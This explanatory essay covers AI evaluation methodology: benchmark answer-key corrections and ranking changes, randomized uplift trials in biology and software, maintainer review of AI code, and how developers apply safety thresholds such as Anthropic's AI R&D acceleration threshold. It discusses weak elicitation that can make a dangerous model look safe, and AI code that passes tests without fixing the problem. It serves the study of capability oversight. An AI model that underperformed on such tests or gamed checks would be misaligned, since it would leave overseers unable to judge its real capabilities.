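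Models also improved after October 2025, so the errors don't explain all of the change in scores. When version 2 came out, Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on its Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on its Tier 4. Epoch AI has since listed a best score of 100 percent on Tier 4.

### When a new answer key can change a ranking

A correction can raise every score without changing which model is best, as it mostly did for FrontierMath. Lu and colleagues studied when the order does change. They use "evaluation contract" to mean the scoring method, the version of the answer key, the cut-off for counting a prediction, the output format and the prompt language. They changed one of these at a time. When they changed the answer key, they froze all predictions, so any difference had to come from the scoring.

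Their main example is programs that read a document and list the relations in it, such as who was born where. These programs find a relation more easily when a single sentence states it than when they have to combine several sentences. Researchers treat a smaller gap in performance between the two cases as a sign of better reasoning.

On 498 documents scored with the original answer key, the gap was 0.0309 larger for a version of the program ATLOP than for its rival P3M (95 percent interval 0.0167 to 0.0455). A published revision of the key added many true relations that the first annotators had missed. When the same predictions were scored with the revised key, the difference was −0.0053 (−0.0190 to 0.0086). The order reversed, but the second interval includes zero, so the safest conclusion is that the two programs no longer clearly differed. The change in the difference between the two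 keys was clearly larger than zero.

Programs had lost points under the old key for finding true relations it didn't list. The new key added 10,887 relations for these documents, and about 71 percent of them span several sentences. Programs that had already found many of these relations gained more than the others, and mainly on one side of the gap.

Lu and colleagues registered their analysis but label this comparison exploratory. They also had to retrain the programs, because the published copies scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results. In their audit, 13 of 57 comparisons changed order. Changing the cut-off for counting a prediction caused ten of these reversals, and changing the answer key caused three, so evaluators who are concerned about rankings should register the cut-off as carefully as the key.

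Some revisions can't change a score. If an evaluator replaces "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false" in both the answer key and the outputs, accuracy stays the same because the same answers still match. This holds for any one-to-one renaming, as long as the scoring doesn't treat a particular label specially. If the evaluator renames the labels only in the key, correct answers will be marked wrong because of a fault in the harness, not because the key has improved.

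When other revisions change *d* of *n* stored answers, a model's accuracy can change by at most *d*/*n*. In the example, 25 of 200 answers changed, so no model's score can move by more than 12.5 percentage points. The actual change is usually smaller, because a model's grade on a task changes only if its answer matches either the old key or the new one. A model that answered 430 to the question about customers is wrong whether the correct answer is listed as 421 or 412. Gains and losses can also cancel, as most of them did here.

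By the same reasoning, two models can't change places if the gap between their scores is larger than their two shifts added together. Suppose an older model scored 50 percent on the original key, 20 points behind examplemodel-4. The new key moved examplemodel-4 by 2.5 points and can't move the older model by more than 12.5. These add up to 15, so the older model can't catch up. If it had scored 60 percent, the evaluator would have to re-score it to find out whether the order changed.

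Changes in order are therefore most common among models that were nearly tied. Lu and colleagues re-scored 45 systems on TACRED, another test of finding relations in text. The corrected key reversed the order of 88 of the 990 pairs, or about 9 percent, and nearly half of these reversals were between systems very close to each other. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports a rank correlation of 0.90 on the ImageNet-Hard sample, which means that about 1 pair in 20 changed order. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the two leading models were a quarter of a point apart before the audit and 3 points apart afterwards.

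If models learned from data with the same errors as the old key, re-scoring can show which existing program did better, but not which method would do better with good training data. With frozen predictions, a program called DREEAM led ATLOP by 0.6 points under the old key for relations and trailed by about 2 under the new one. But when Lu and colleagues retrained both on corrected data, DREEAM led again, by 0.48 points (0.07 to 0.88).

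### Whether to change the key during a comparison

Some evaluators prefer never to change an answer key while a comparison is under way. People often discover errors by studying the newest model's failures, so corrections tend to be made when they help that model. If the evaluator makes them one at a time, models tested in March and in June are scored with different keys. Re-scoring every model solves this only if the old outputs still exist and the questions haven't changed. Most rankings stay the same even after large corrections, so waiting does little harm if the goal is only to learn which of two models is better.

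Waiting does more harm when the absolute score matters. The company needs to know whether the model reaches 75 percent, not whether it beats another model. A safety team may want to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task at all, and an answer key that rejects correct answers makes the model look safer than it is. FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for about nineteen months. During that time, a reader could have concluded that GPT-5.4 Pro failed half the problems in Tiers 1–3, when it could probably solve more than four-fifths of them.

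Label errors can also distort more complicated conclusions, even when the ranking of models stays the same. Researchers sometimes ask whether a type of model does better on difficult images than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. For 22 models that connect images with text, correcting the labels on ImageNet-Hard changed the result from 3.7 points worse than predicted to 2.1 points better.

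The best compromise is to announce faults promptly but change the answer key only once, after a complete audit. Epoch AI did roughly this in 2026. In May it warned readers that the existing scores were unreliable, and a month later it published a corrected version of the benchmark instead of releasing fixes one by one. An evaluator can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping a public list of reported faults and finishing the current comparison with the old key. If a decision depends on the exact score, delaying it is safer than patching a few tasks and going ahead.

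The new version should have a number that warns readers not to mix old and new scores. With 25 corrections, the evaluator calls it 2.0.0 instead of 1.0.1, because programmers change the first number when a new release isn't compatible with the last one. The change log could look like this:

| Field | Entry for version 2.0.0 |
|---|---|
| Corrected answers | 25, for both the original and the hidden data files. The old answers counted duplicate rows. |
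| Deleted tasks | None |
| Reworded tasks | None, so stored programs remain valid |
| How the fault came to light | The evaluator recounted a failed task after seeing the score |
| Audit | All 200 tasks, by two reviewers who saw no programs or results |
| Effect on examplemodel-4 | 15 failures became passes and 10 passes became failures. The score went from 70.0 to 72.5 percent. |
| Earlier version | 1.0.0, kept for auditors together with its hash |

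Epoch AI's public log for FrontierMath gives only the date and the number of problems corrected or removed in each part. That protects the private problems, but outsiders can't tell whether the corrections favoured a particular model. Epoch AI can keep the problems secret and still publish how many grades went up and how many went down for each model it tested. It can also publish a hash of the full log so that auditors can check the log against it.

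## When a benchmark and a test on people or real work disagree

examplemodel-4 scores 72.5 percent on the company's benchmark with the corrected answer key. Suppose the company's analysts get 90 percent of such questions right without AI. Would they do better with the model?

Whether the model makes analysts more accurate depends on how well they check its work. Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the analysts fix, and *d* the share of its right answers that they wrongly change. Their accuracy with the model is *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Suppose the benchmark score stays the same and *d* is 2 percent. Analysts who fix 80 percent of the mistakes get 93 percent of the questions right, which is better than working alone. If they fix only 60 percent, they get 88 percent right, which is worse.

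A benchmark score estimates how often a model solves tasks by itself. A randomised trial estimates how much access to the model changes what people achieve, and an expert review estimates how often finished work is good enough to use. These quantities can differ even when all three are measured correctly. But a gap can also come from old models, poor prompting, small samples or unsuitable scoring, so those are worth checking first.

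### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

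In a randomized trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks with a harmless virus that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

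The team registered one primary outcome, completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of 77 people completed all three with AI, compared with 5 of 76 without it.

| Measurement | Status | With AI | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Registered primary outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.76 |
| Growing cells | Registered secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
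| Growing cells, regular attenders only | Planned supporting analysis | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Success across all five tasks, pooled | Chosen afterwards | | | 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.7 to 2.6) |

The only significant result in the table excludes people who stopped attending, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The bias is probably small, since the analysis excluded 13 people from one group and 12 from the other. The team added the pooled analysis because so few people had finished the core tasks. It suggests that AI helped a little, but it is exploratory and its interval is consistent with no effect.

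Hong and colleagues also made two changes to their plan during the trial, both before unblinding. They replaced the registered statistical test, which is unreliable with so few successes. After the last session, they lowered the threshold for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little DNA.

**Could the sample have been too small?** The team had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The observed difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −10 to 7. That interval rules out the 21-point improvement the team had planned for and the 15-point improvement that experts and practised forecasters had predicted on average, but not one below about 7 points. If AI had roughly doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 12 percent, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance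 of detecting the increase. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, recommends stating this kind of limit in any study of whether AI helps people.

The age of the models can't explain why the trial conflicts with the benchmarks, because o3 was among them. Another study also suggests that the conflict comes from the tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved on a computer. Those given models similar to the trial's were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had just 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between the two conditions instead of being randomly assigned to one, but the effect is very large. Beginners could apparently get good answers from these models but had trouble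 using them in laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Poor use of the models probably contributed too. In the computer study, the models alone often did better than beginners who used them, and in the laboratory study, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but better prompting might still have helped, since people who are struggling may also ask more questions.

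The primary outcome was also strict, since someone who completed two core tasks counted the same as someone who completed none. When the team later split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. That's weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that leads on early steps will tend to lead on later ones too.

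The trial measured how access to mid-2025 models affected these beginners over eight weeks, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, or whether a beginner could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies, which should instead describe how AI changes the way people work. Description is useful. For example, Hong and colleagues found from chat logs that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, which no success rate would have revealed. But without a registered primary outcome, readers could cite either the cell results as proof that AI helps or the core tasks as proof that it doesn't.

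### Experienced software developers

METR's best-known trial is now mostly of historical interest, but the problems with repeating it are still relevant. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

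The best models of the time could solve roughly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But the developers in the trial had to meet the standards of large, mature projects as well as pass tests. They also had years of experience with the code, which left less for AI to add. The sample was small and the confidence interval barely excludes zero, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. The trial can't show how AI affects newcomers to a project, or how today's models affect developers at any level of experience.

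In August 2025 METR began a follow-up in which 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

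Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on 60 of them and 50 percent on the other 40, for an average of 26 percent. If the developer keeps half of the 40 out of the trial, the average for the remaining 80 tasks is 20 percent. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair for tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for the missing ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favour large savings, which is a useful scenario but not a measurement of the missing tasks.

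The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. One participant wrote that they had held back important or daunting tasks because they were afraid of having to do them without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*).

The follow-up had other difficulties. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task.

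METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also help prevent developers from holding tasks back, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Whichever design METR chooses, it could pre-register how many tasks developers may hold back before it stops treating the estimated time savings as reliable.

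### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Automated tests check whether code works. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial. It passed the tests 38 percent of the time, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that a project could accept unchanged. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all solutions that pass were acceptable, reviewers would reject four out of four 6 percent of the time. A rejected solution could still save time, because the reviewers estimated that these four needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

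In a later, larger review, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to judge 296 AI-written solutions to 95 tasks, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also judged 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model approved as often as the human solutions would score 100 percent. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

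METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the human approval rate. With only 47 human solutions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. That would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

Some of the gap arose because the tests were too lenient. The maintainers found solutions that passed but didn't fix the problem or broke other code. They rejected others only for their style, which matters less to someone who just needs a working program. The maintainers may also have been too strict, although dividing by 0.68 corrects for this if they were equally strict with human and AI code. If they recognised some human solutions and approved them for that reason, the correction is too small and the gap looks bigger than it is. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI.

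Weak elicitation is also a serious possibility. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR says that better prompts could probably fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly than the test scores, but this trend was weak and mostly disappeared when METR looked only at the leading models. It's therefore unclear whether the gap is larger or smaller for current models.

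This design shows how often a first attempt is ready to use. To find out how much time the model saves, METR would have to measure how long developers take to finish the job with and without it.

### Are studies of people out of date when they appear?

Critics of human studies point out that AI changes faster than researchers can recruit participants. Developers released four frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and its results came out six months after the last session. The METR participant quoted above thought it would be a mistake to cite the slowdown three months later.

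*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured a similar problem in 12,668 papers that evaluated language models. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The estimate depends partly on guesses about when researchers ran their tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested models on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit covers evaluations of all kinds, so it doesn't show that studies of people lag more than other research. Many researchers may simply have tested cheaper models.

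The critics are right that a null result from 2025 is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, though some parts of a trial stay useful for longer. Experts disagreed about how much a beginner could do with only the internet until the laboratory trial provided an estimate, which future results can be compared with. But repeating the comparison will get harder as search engines add AI features and people become less willing to work without AI.

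One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR, suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks for models released in between. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but adding another model to an existing trial is fairly cheap. The author limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. A developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. The proposal assumes that a benchmark score will continue to mean about the same thing for new models, which a few trials can't establish.

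A long trial also needs a rule for models released while it is running. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed, so that the result applies to a known system. Hong and colleagues instead added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, which made the trial more realistic but made its result harder to attribute to particular models. Either choice is reasonable if the team registers it.

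### Deciding in advance which measurement counts

An evaluator who plans to use several measurements should write down which one decides each claim, and what it will mean if they disagree. The company in the example could register these entries:

| Claim | What decides it | Meaning of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer routine questions by itself | The share of the 200 tasks it solves | If analysts gain nothing from the model, this claim can still be true. |
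| Analysts get more questions right with the model | A trial that randomly allows or forbids the model for each question | If the benchmark score is high but the trial shows no benefit, the company claims no benefit and studies how analysts check answers. |
| The model's reports are ready for clients | Senior analysts, who review human and AI reports without knowing which is which | If the numbers are right but the reviewers reject the reports, the company treats them as drafts. |

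The plan also needs to state the smallest effect that matters, because "no significant difference" can mean either that the model doesn't help or that the trial was too small. The company might set this at 3 percentage points. If the whole confidence interval lies below 3 points, the company concludes that the model has no useful benefit. If the whole interval lies above zero, it concludes that analysts do better with the model. Any other result is inconclusive. With 100 questions in each group and accuracy near 90 percent, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the trial would probably be inconclusive. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 770 questions in each group.

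Amazon's researchers used a similar approach to test whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets separate criteria for the quality of the instructions and for the improvement over public tools, and makes the improvement the core criterion. Experts sometimes rated the instructions as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in only one of four weapon categories. Because the criteria were separate, they could report both findings without treating good instructions as proof that the model had made people more capable.

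It can also help to ask in advance what a result would mean. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what would follow if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made people five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgment, but recording it makes it harder to dismiss or exaggerate such a result later.

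Ranking the measurements in advance doesn't make the top one reliable. If METR had registered completion time as decisive for its follow-up, the missing tasks would have biased the result just as much. The company should also register when a measurement stops being decisive, for example if analysts hold back more than 10 percent of their questions. The ranking may also need to depend on the kind of claim. A small trial that finds no benefit is a good reason not to advertise one, but a poor reason to ignore a high benchmark score when the concern is that a model could help someone do harm.

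## Reporting the disagreement and acting on it

The evaluator now has two scores for the same 200 programs, 70.0 percent with the registered answer key and 72.5 percent with the corrected one. The developer's own benchmark gives 85 percent. People arguing for or against the company adopting the model will quote whichever number best supports their case, so the evaluator should make the differences obvious in the report.

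### What an honest report contains

The registered score goes first because the evaluator fixed its method before seeing any results. The corrected score goes beside it, and each is labeled with the version number of its answer key. Readers can use the corrected score as the best estimate of the model's ability, or the registered score if they distrust the audit. In the example, the core of the report fits in a table.

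| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered score | 140 of 200 tasks, or 70.0 percent (95 percent interval 63.6 to 76.4), with task version 1.0.0 |
| Corrected score | 145 of 200 tasks, or 72.5 percent (66.3 to 78.7), with task version 2.0.0 |
| Decision | None. The audit found 25 faulty tasks, and the plan allows at most 20. |
| Deviations | Four log entries, attached. Only the repeat of four tasks with leaked solutions changed the score, from 71.0 to 70.0 percent. |
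| Audit | Two reviewers checked all 200 tasks without seeing the model's programs or results. One is an analyst from another department, who might use the model if it passes. The other is an outside contractor on a fixed fee. |
| Confirmatory | Both scores, because the plan already contained the rule for correcting the key |
| Exploratory | The model's trouble with duplicate rows, the score of 75.3 percent without refusals, and all explanations of the gap with the developer's 85 percent |

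The audit entry covers the reviewers' interests because even a careful reviewer may lean towards the result that suits them. Outside auditors have interests too. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On its website, METR names five AI companies it has worked with and says they have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator who depends on a company for access might hesitate to publish something that would end that access. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports anyway, but readers can only take this dependence into account if they know about it.

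### What STREAM and the EU code ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Many of them, such as the exact model version, the elicitation and the margin of error, already appear in the example's plan and report. STREAM goes further by asking developers to state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has the dangerous capability ("rule in") or lacks it ("rule out"), and whether they chose those ranges before or after the run. It also asks them to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this publicly or with a credible third party.

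In one of STREAM's invented examples, beginners score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger and leads to more testing. Readers would not learn from the score alone that a low result is stronger evidence than a high one.

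Under STREAM, the developer should also report how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen them.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a badly flawed test that it described well. None of the 28 criteria covers reporting the original score beside a corrected one, or disclosing what the people who audited the answer key stood to gain. Evaluators who use STREAM as a checklist should add both.

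Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories send a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time they release the model. The report explains why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Signatories also define levels of risk in measurable terms and leave a safety margin for errors, such as a test that fails to reveal everything the model can do. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

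The code requires a dated log of changes when a developer revises its report, so a corrected score should come with an explanation. But the full report goes to the regulator, and the public may get only a summary. STREAM is more useful to outside readers because it gives credit only for information in the published report.

### Matching the decision rule to the cost of error

Suppose the 200 tasks had tested a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, and a success rate of 75 percent would call for extra safeguards. The whole 95 percent interval lies above 75 percent if the model solves at least 161 tasks, and below it if the model solves 137 or fewer. If the model solves between 138 and 160, the test has neither shown the capability nor ruled it out.

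A developer should advertise that its model reaches 75 percent only if the model solves at least 161 tasks, and a safety team should go without the safeguards only if the model solves 137 or fewer. The model solved 140 with the original key and 145 with the corrected one, and the upper end of the interval is above 75 percent in both cases. With either key, the developer can't make the claim and the safety team can't skip the safeguards.

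More generally, the rule should depend on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let *q* be the probability that the model's true success rate is at least 75 percent, *M* the loss from leaving out safeguards that were needed, and *F* the loss from adding safeguards that weren't. Adding them has the lower expected loss if *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, or *q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the evaluator had no view about the model before the test, *q* is about 6 percent with the original key and 21 percent with the corrected one.

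| Cost of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Add safeguards if *q* is above | Original key (*q* = 6%) | Corrected key (*q* = 21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | No | No |
| 10 times as high | 9% | No | Yes |
| 39 times as high | 2.5% | Yes | Yes |

The last row matches the rule of acting unless the 95 percent interval excludes the capability, which treats a missed danger as about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be far too low for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, and too high for one that might occasionally help a student cheat. In the middle row, the corrected key changes the decision, so a team whose ratio is in that range can't act until the audit is finished.

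These probabilities account only for chance in which tasks the evaluator collected, not for weak elicitation, which can make a dangerous model look safe. If a persistent user could turn the 24 refusals, time-outs and unreadable outputs into successes, the model would score 84.5 percent with the corrected key. A safety team should investigate such failures before relying on the interval.

A safety plan also has to specify what happens if the benchmark is unusable. In the example, the company makes no decision and its analysts carry on as before, which does little harm. But if a developer is about to release a dangerous model, making no decision could mean releasing it without safeguards. The plan should therefore keep the safeguards in place until a better test rules out the danger.

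### When a test can no longer settle the question

Large AI developers have published safety frameworks in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise certain safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. These promises resemble a registered decision rule but are harder to apply, because no single benchmark measures the real-world abilities that trigger them.

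In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. It had not established that the model could give serious help to people trying to make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry because it could not rule this out.

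The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit for beginners from models of that generation. This doesn't make the precautions a mistake, because nobody had the result at the time and the trial couldn't exclude a small benefit. The decisions are fairly easy to trust, since each company took on extra work and restricted its own product.

A developer's conclusion that its model is still below the threshold deserves more suspicion when the test is saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show how capable they are. *wunan's shortform* quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk's criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5. All the tests of whether the model could speed up AI research were nearly saturated, and the median estimate among heavy users in a staff survey was that the model made them about twice as productive. Wijk thought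 Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration, although he suspected the survey estimates were too high. wunan didn't believe the estimates either, because developers in METR's first trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

Anthropic used a survey again in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A survey can reasonably replace a saturated test, but the developer should say in advance which answers would count against its conclusion.

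### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the pace of AI progress by contributing to research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

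With so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. The public wording suits a rule that requires action only if somebody shows that the threshold was crossed. The private estimate would already have been enough under a rule that requires action unless a crossing is ruled out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give an early warning.

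On 5 November METR also published its own estimate, after about eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Using benchmark scores alone, it estimated 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

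In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold might therefore depend on whether the threshold counts the whole speed-up or only AI's share. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Registering a definition of the primary outcome is meant to prevent this kind of ambiguity.

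The estimate has several weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump. Allowing for this lowers the trend in the benchmark scores to about 1.4. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic removed most of it from the public version. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes sceptics who objected to the missing data, or who thought Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing explained its progress. The sceptics it names work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its author works at OpenAI, so they too have an interest in the matter.

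On 9 November, Anthropic's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

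### Does judgement defeat the purpose of a threshold?

A developer sets a threshold in advance so that it can't decide what counts as dangerous after learning how much the safeguards would cost. If the developer's own expectations can trigger the threshold, it can choose when to expect something, and outsiders can't check what it expects. The same freedom would let a less careful company explain away a bad result.

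Developers can also change the promise itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 was released under ASL-3 without everything Anthropic had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the new version did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise also included tests for early warning signs, which the new version left out. A marked-up file on Anthropic's website showed the change, but the main list of revisions didn't mention it. An amendment is legitimate if the earlier version stays readable, but readers also need to be able to find the amendment.

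However, a fixed test can contain errors. FrontierMath had errors in 42 percent of its problems, and a team that had tied a safety threshold to its first version would have underestimated every model. A measure can also miss the capabilities it is supposed to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers to do more of the training it doesn't measure.

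Waiting for observed results can also leave too little time. If a developer needs six months to improve its security and its next model arrives in three, it has to act on the results it expects. This is a good argument for Anthropic's decision in November.

A developer should be free to use its judgement to add safeguards early, but should have to meet a registered criterion, or get an outsider's agreement, to conclude that a threshold has not been reached. This approach can reconcile the two sides. It will produce some false alarms, and if they are burdensome the developer should improve the test. The developer should also register what it will do once the threshold is met, because announcing this early achieves little if no action follows. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic said in its filing only that it was evaluating the implications.

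### Who decides, and what evaluators need to see

A third reviewer can settle the simplest disagreements between an evaluator and a developer, which are about facts, such as whether a stored answer is wrong. It is harder to settle whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, because the developer knows more than anyone else and has the most to lose. In November METR could publish its opinion, but it couldn't require Anthropic to do anything.

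The evaluator should make the final decision about what its own report concludes. If it believes the developer's model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule this out, the stricter safeguards should apply until someone independent of both the evaluator and the developer has decided. One of STREAM's invented examples shows how this could work. Three of the eight people on a safety team disagree with the team's conclusion, so three outside experts review the arguments for three days and support the majority by two votes to one. The company's leaders accept the conclusion but bring forward the model's next test, and they send all the opinions to the British and American government testing institutes.

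For the most serious risks, a government institute or a regulator is a better judge than a panel that the developer chose. Either may be slow or lack the expertise, so the plan should set a deadline for the decision. Letting the evaluator decide would be quicker, but evaluators make mistakes too. METR reported that its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more information.

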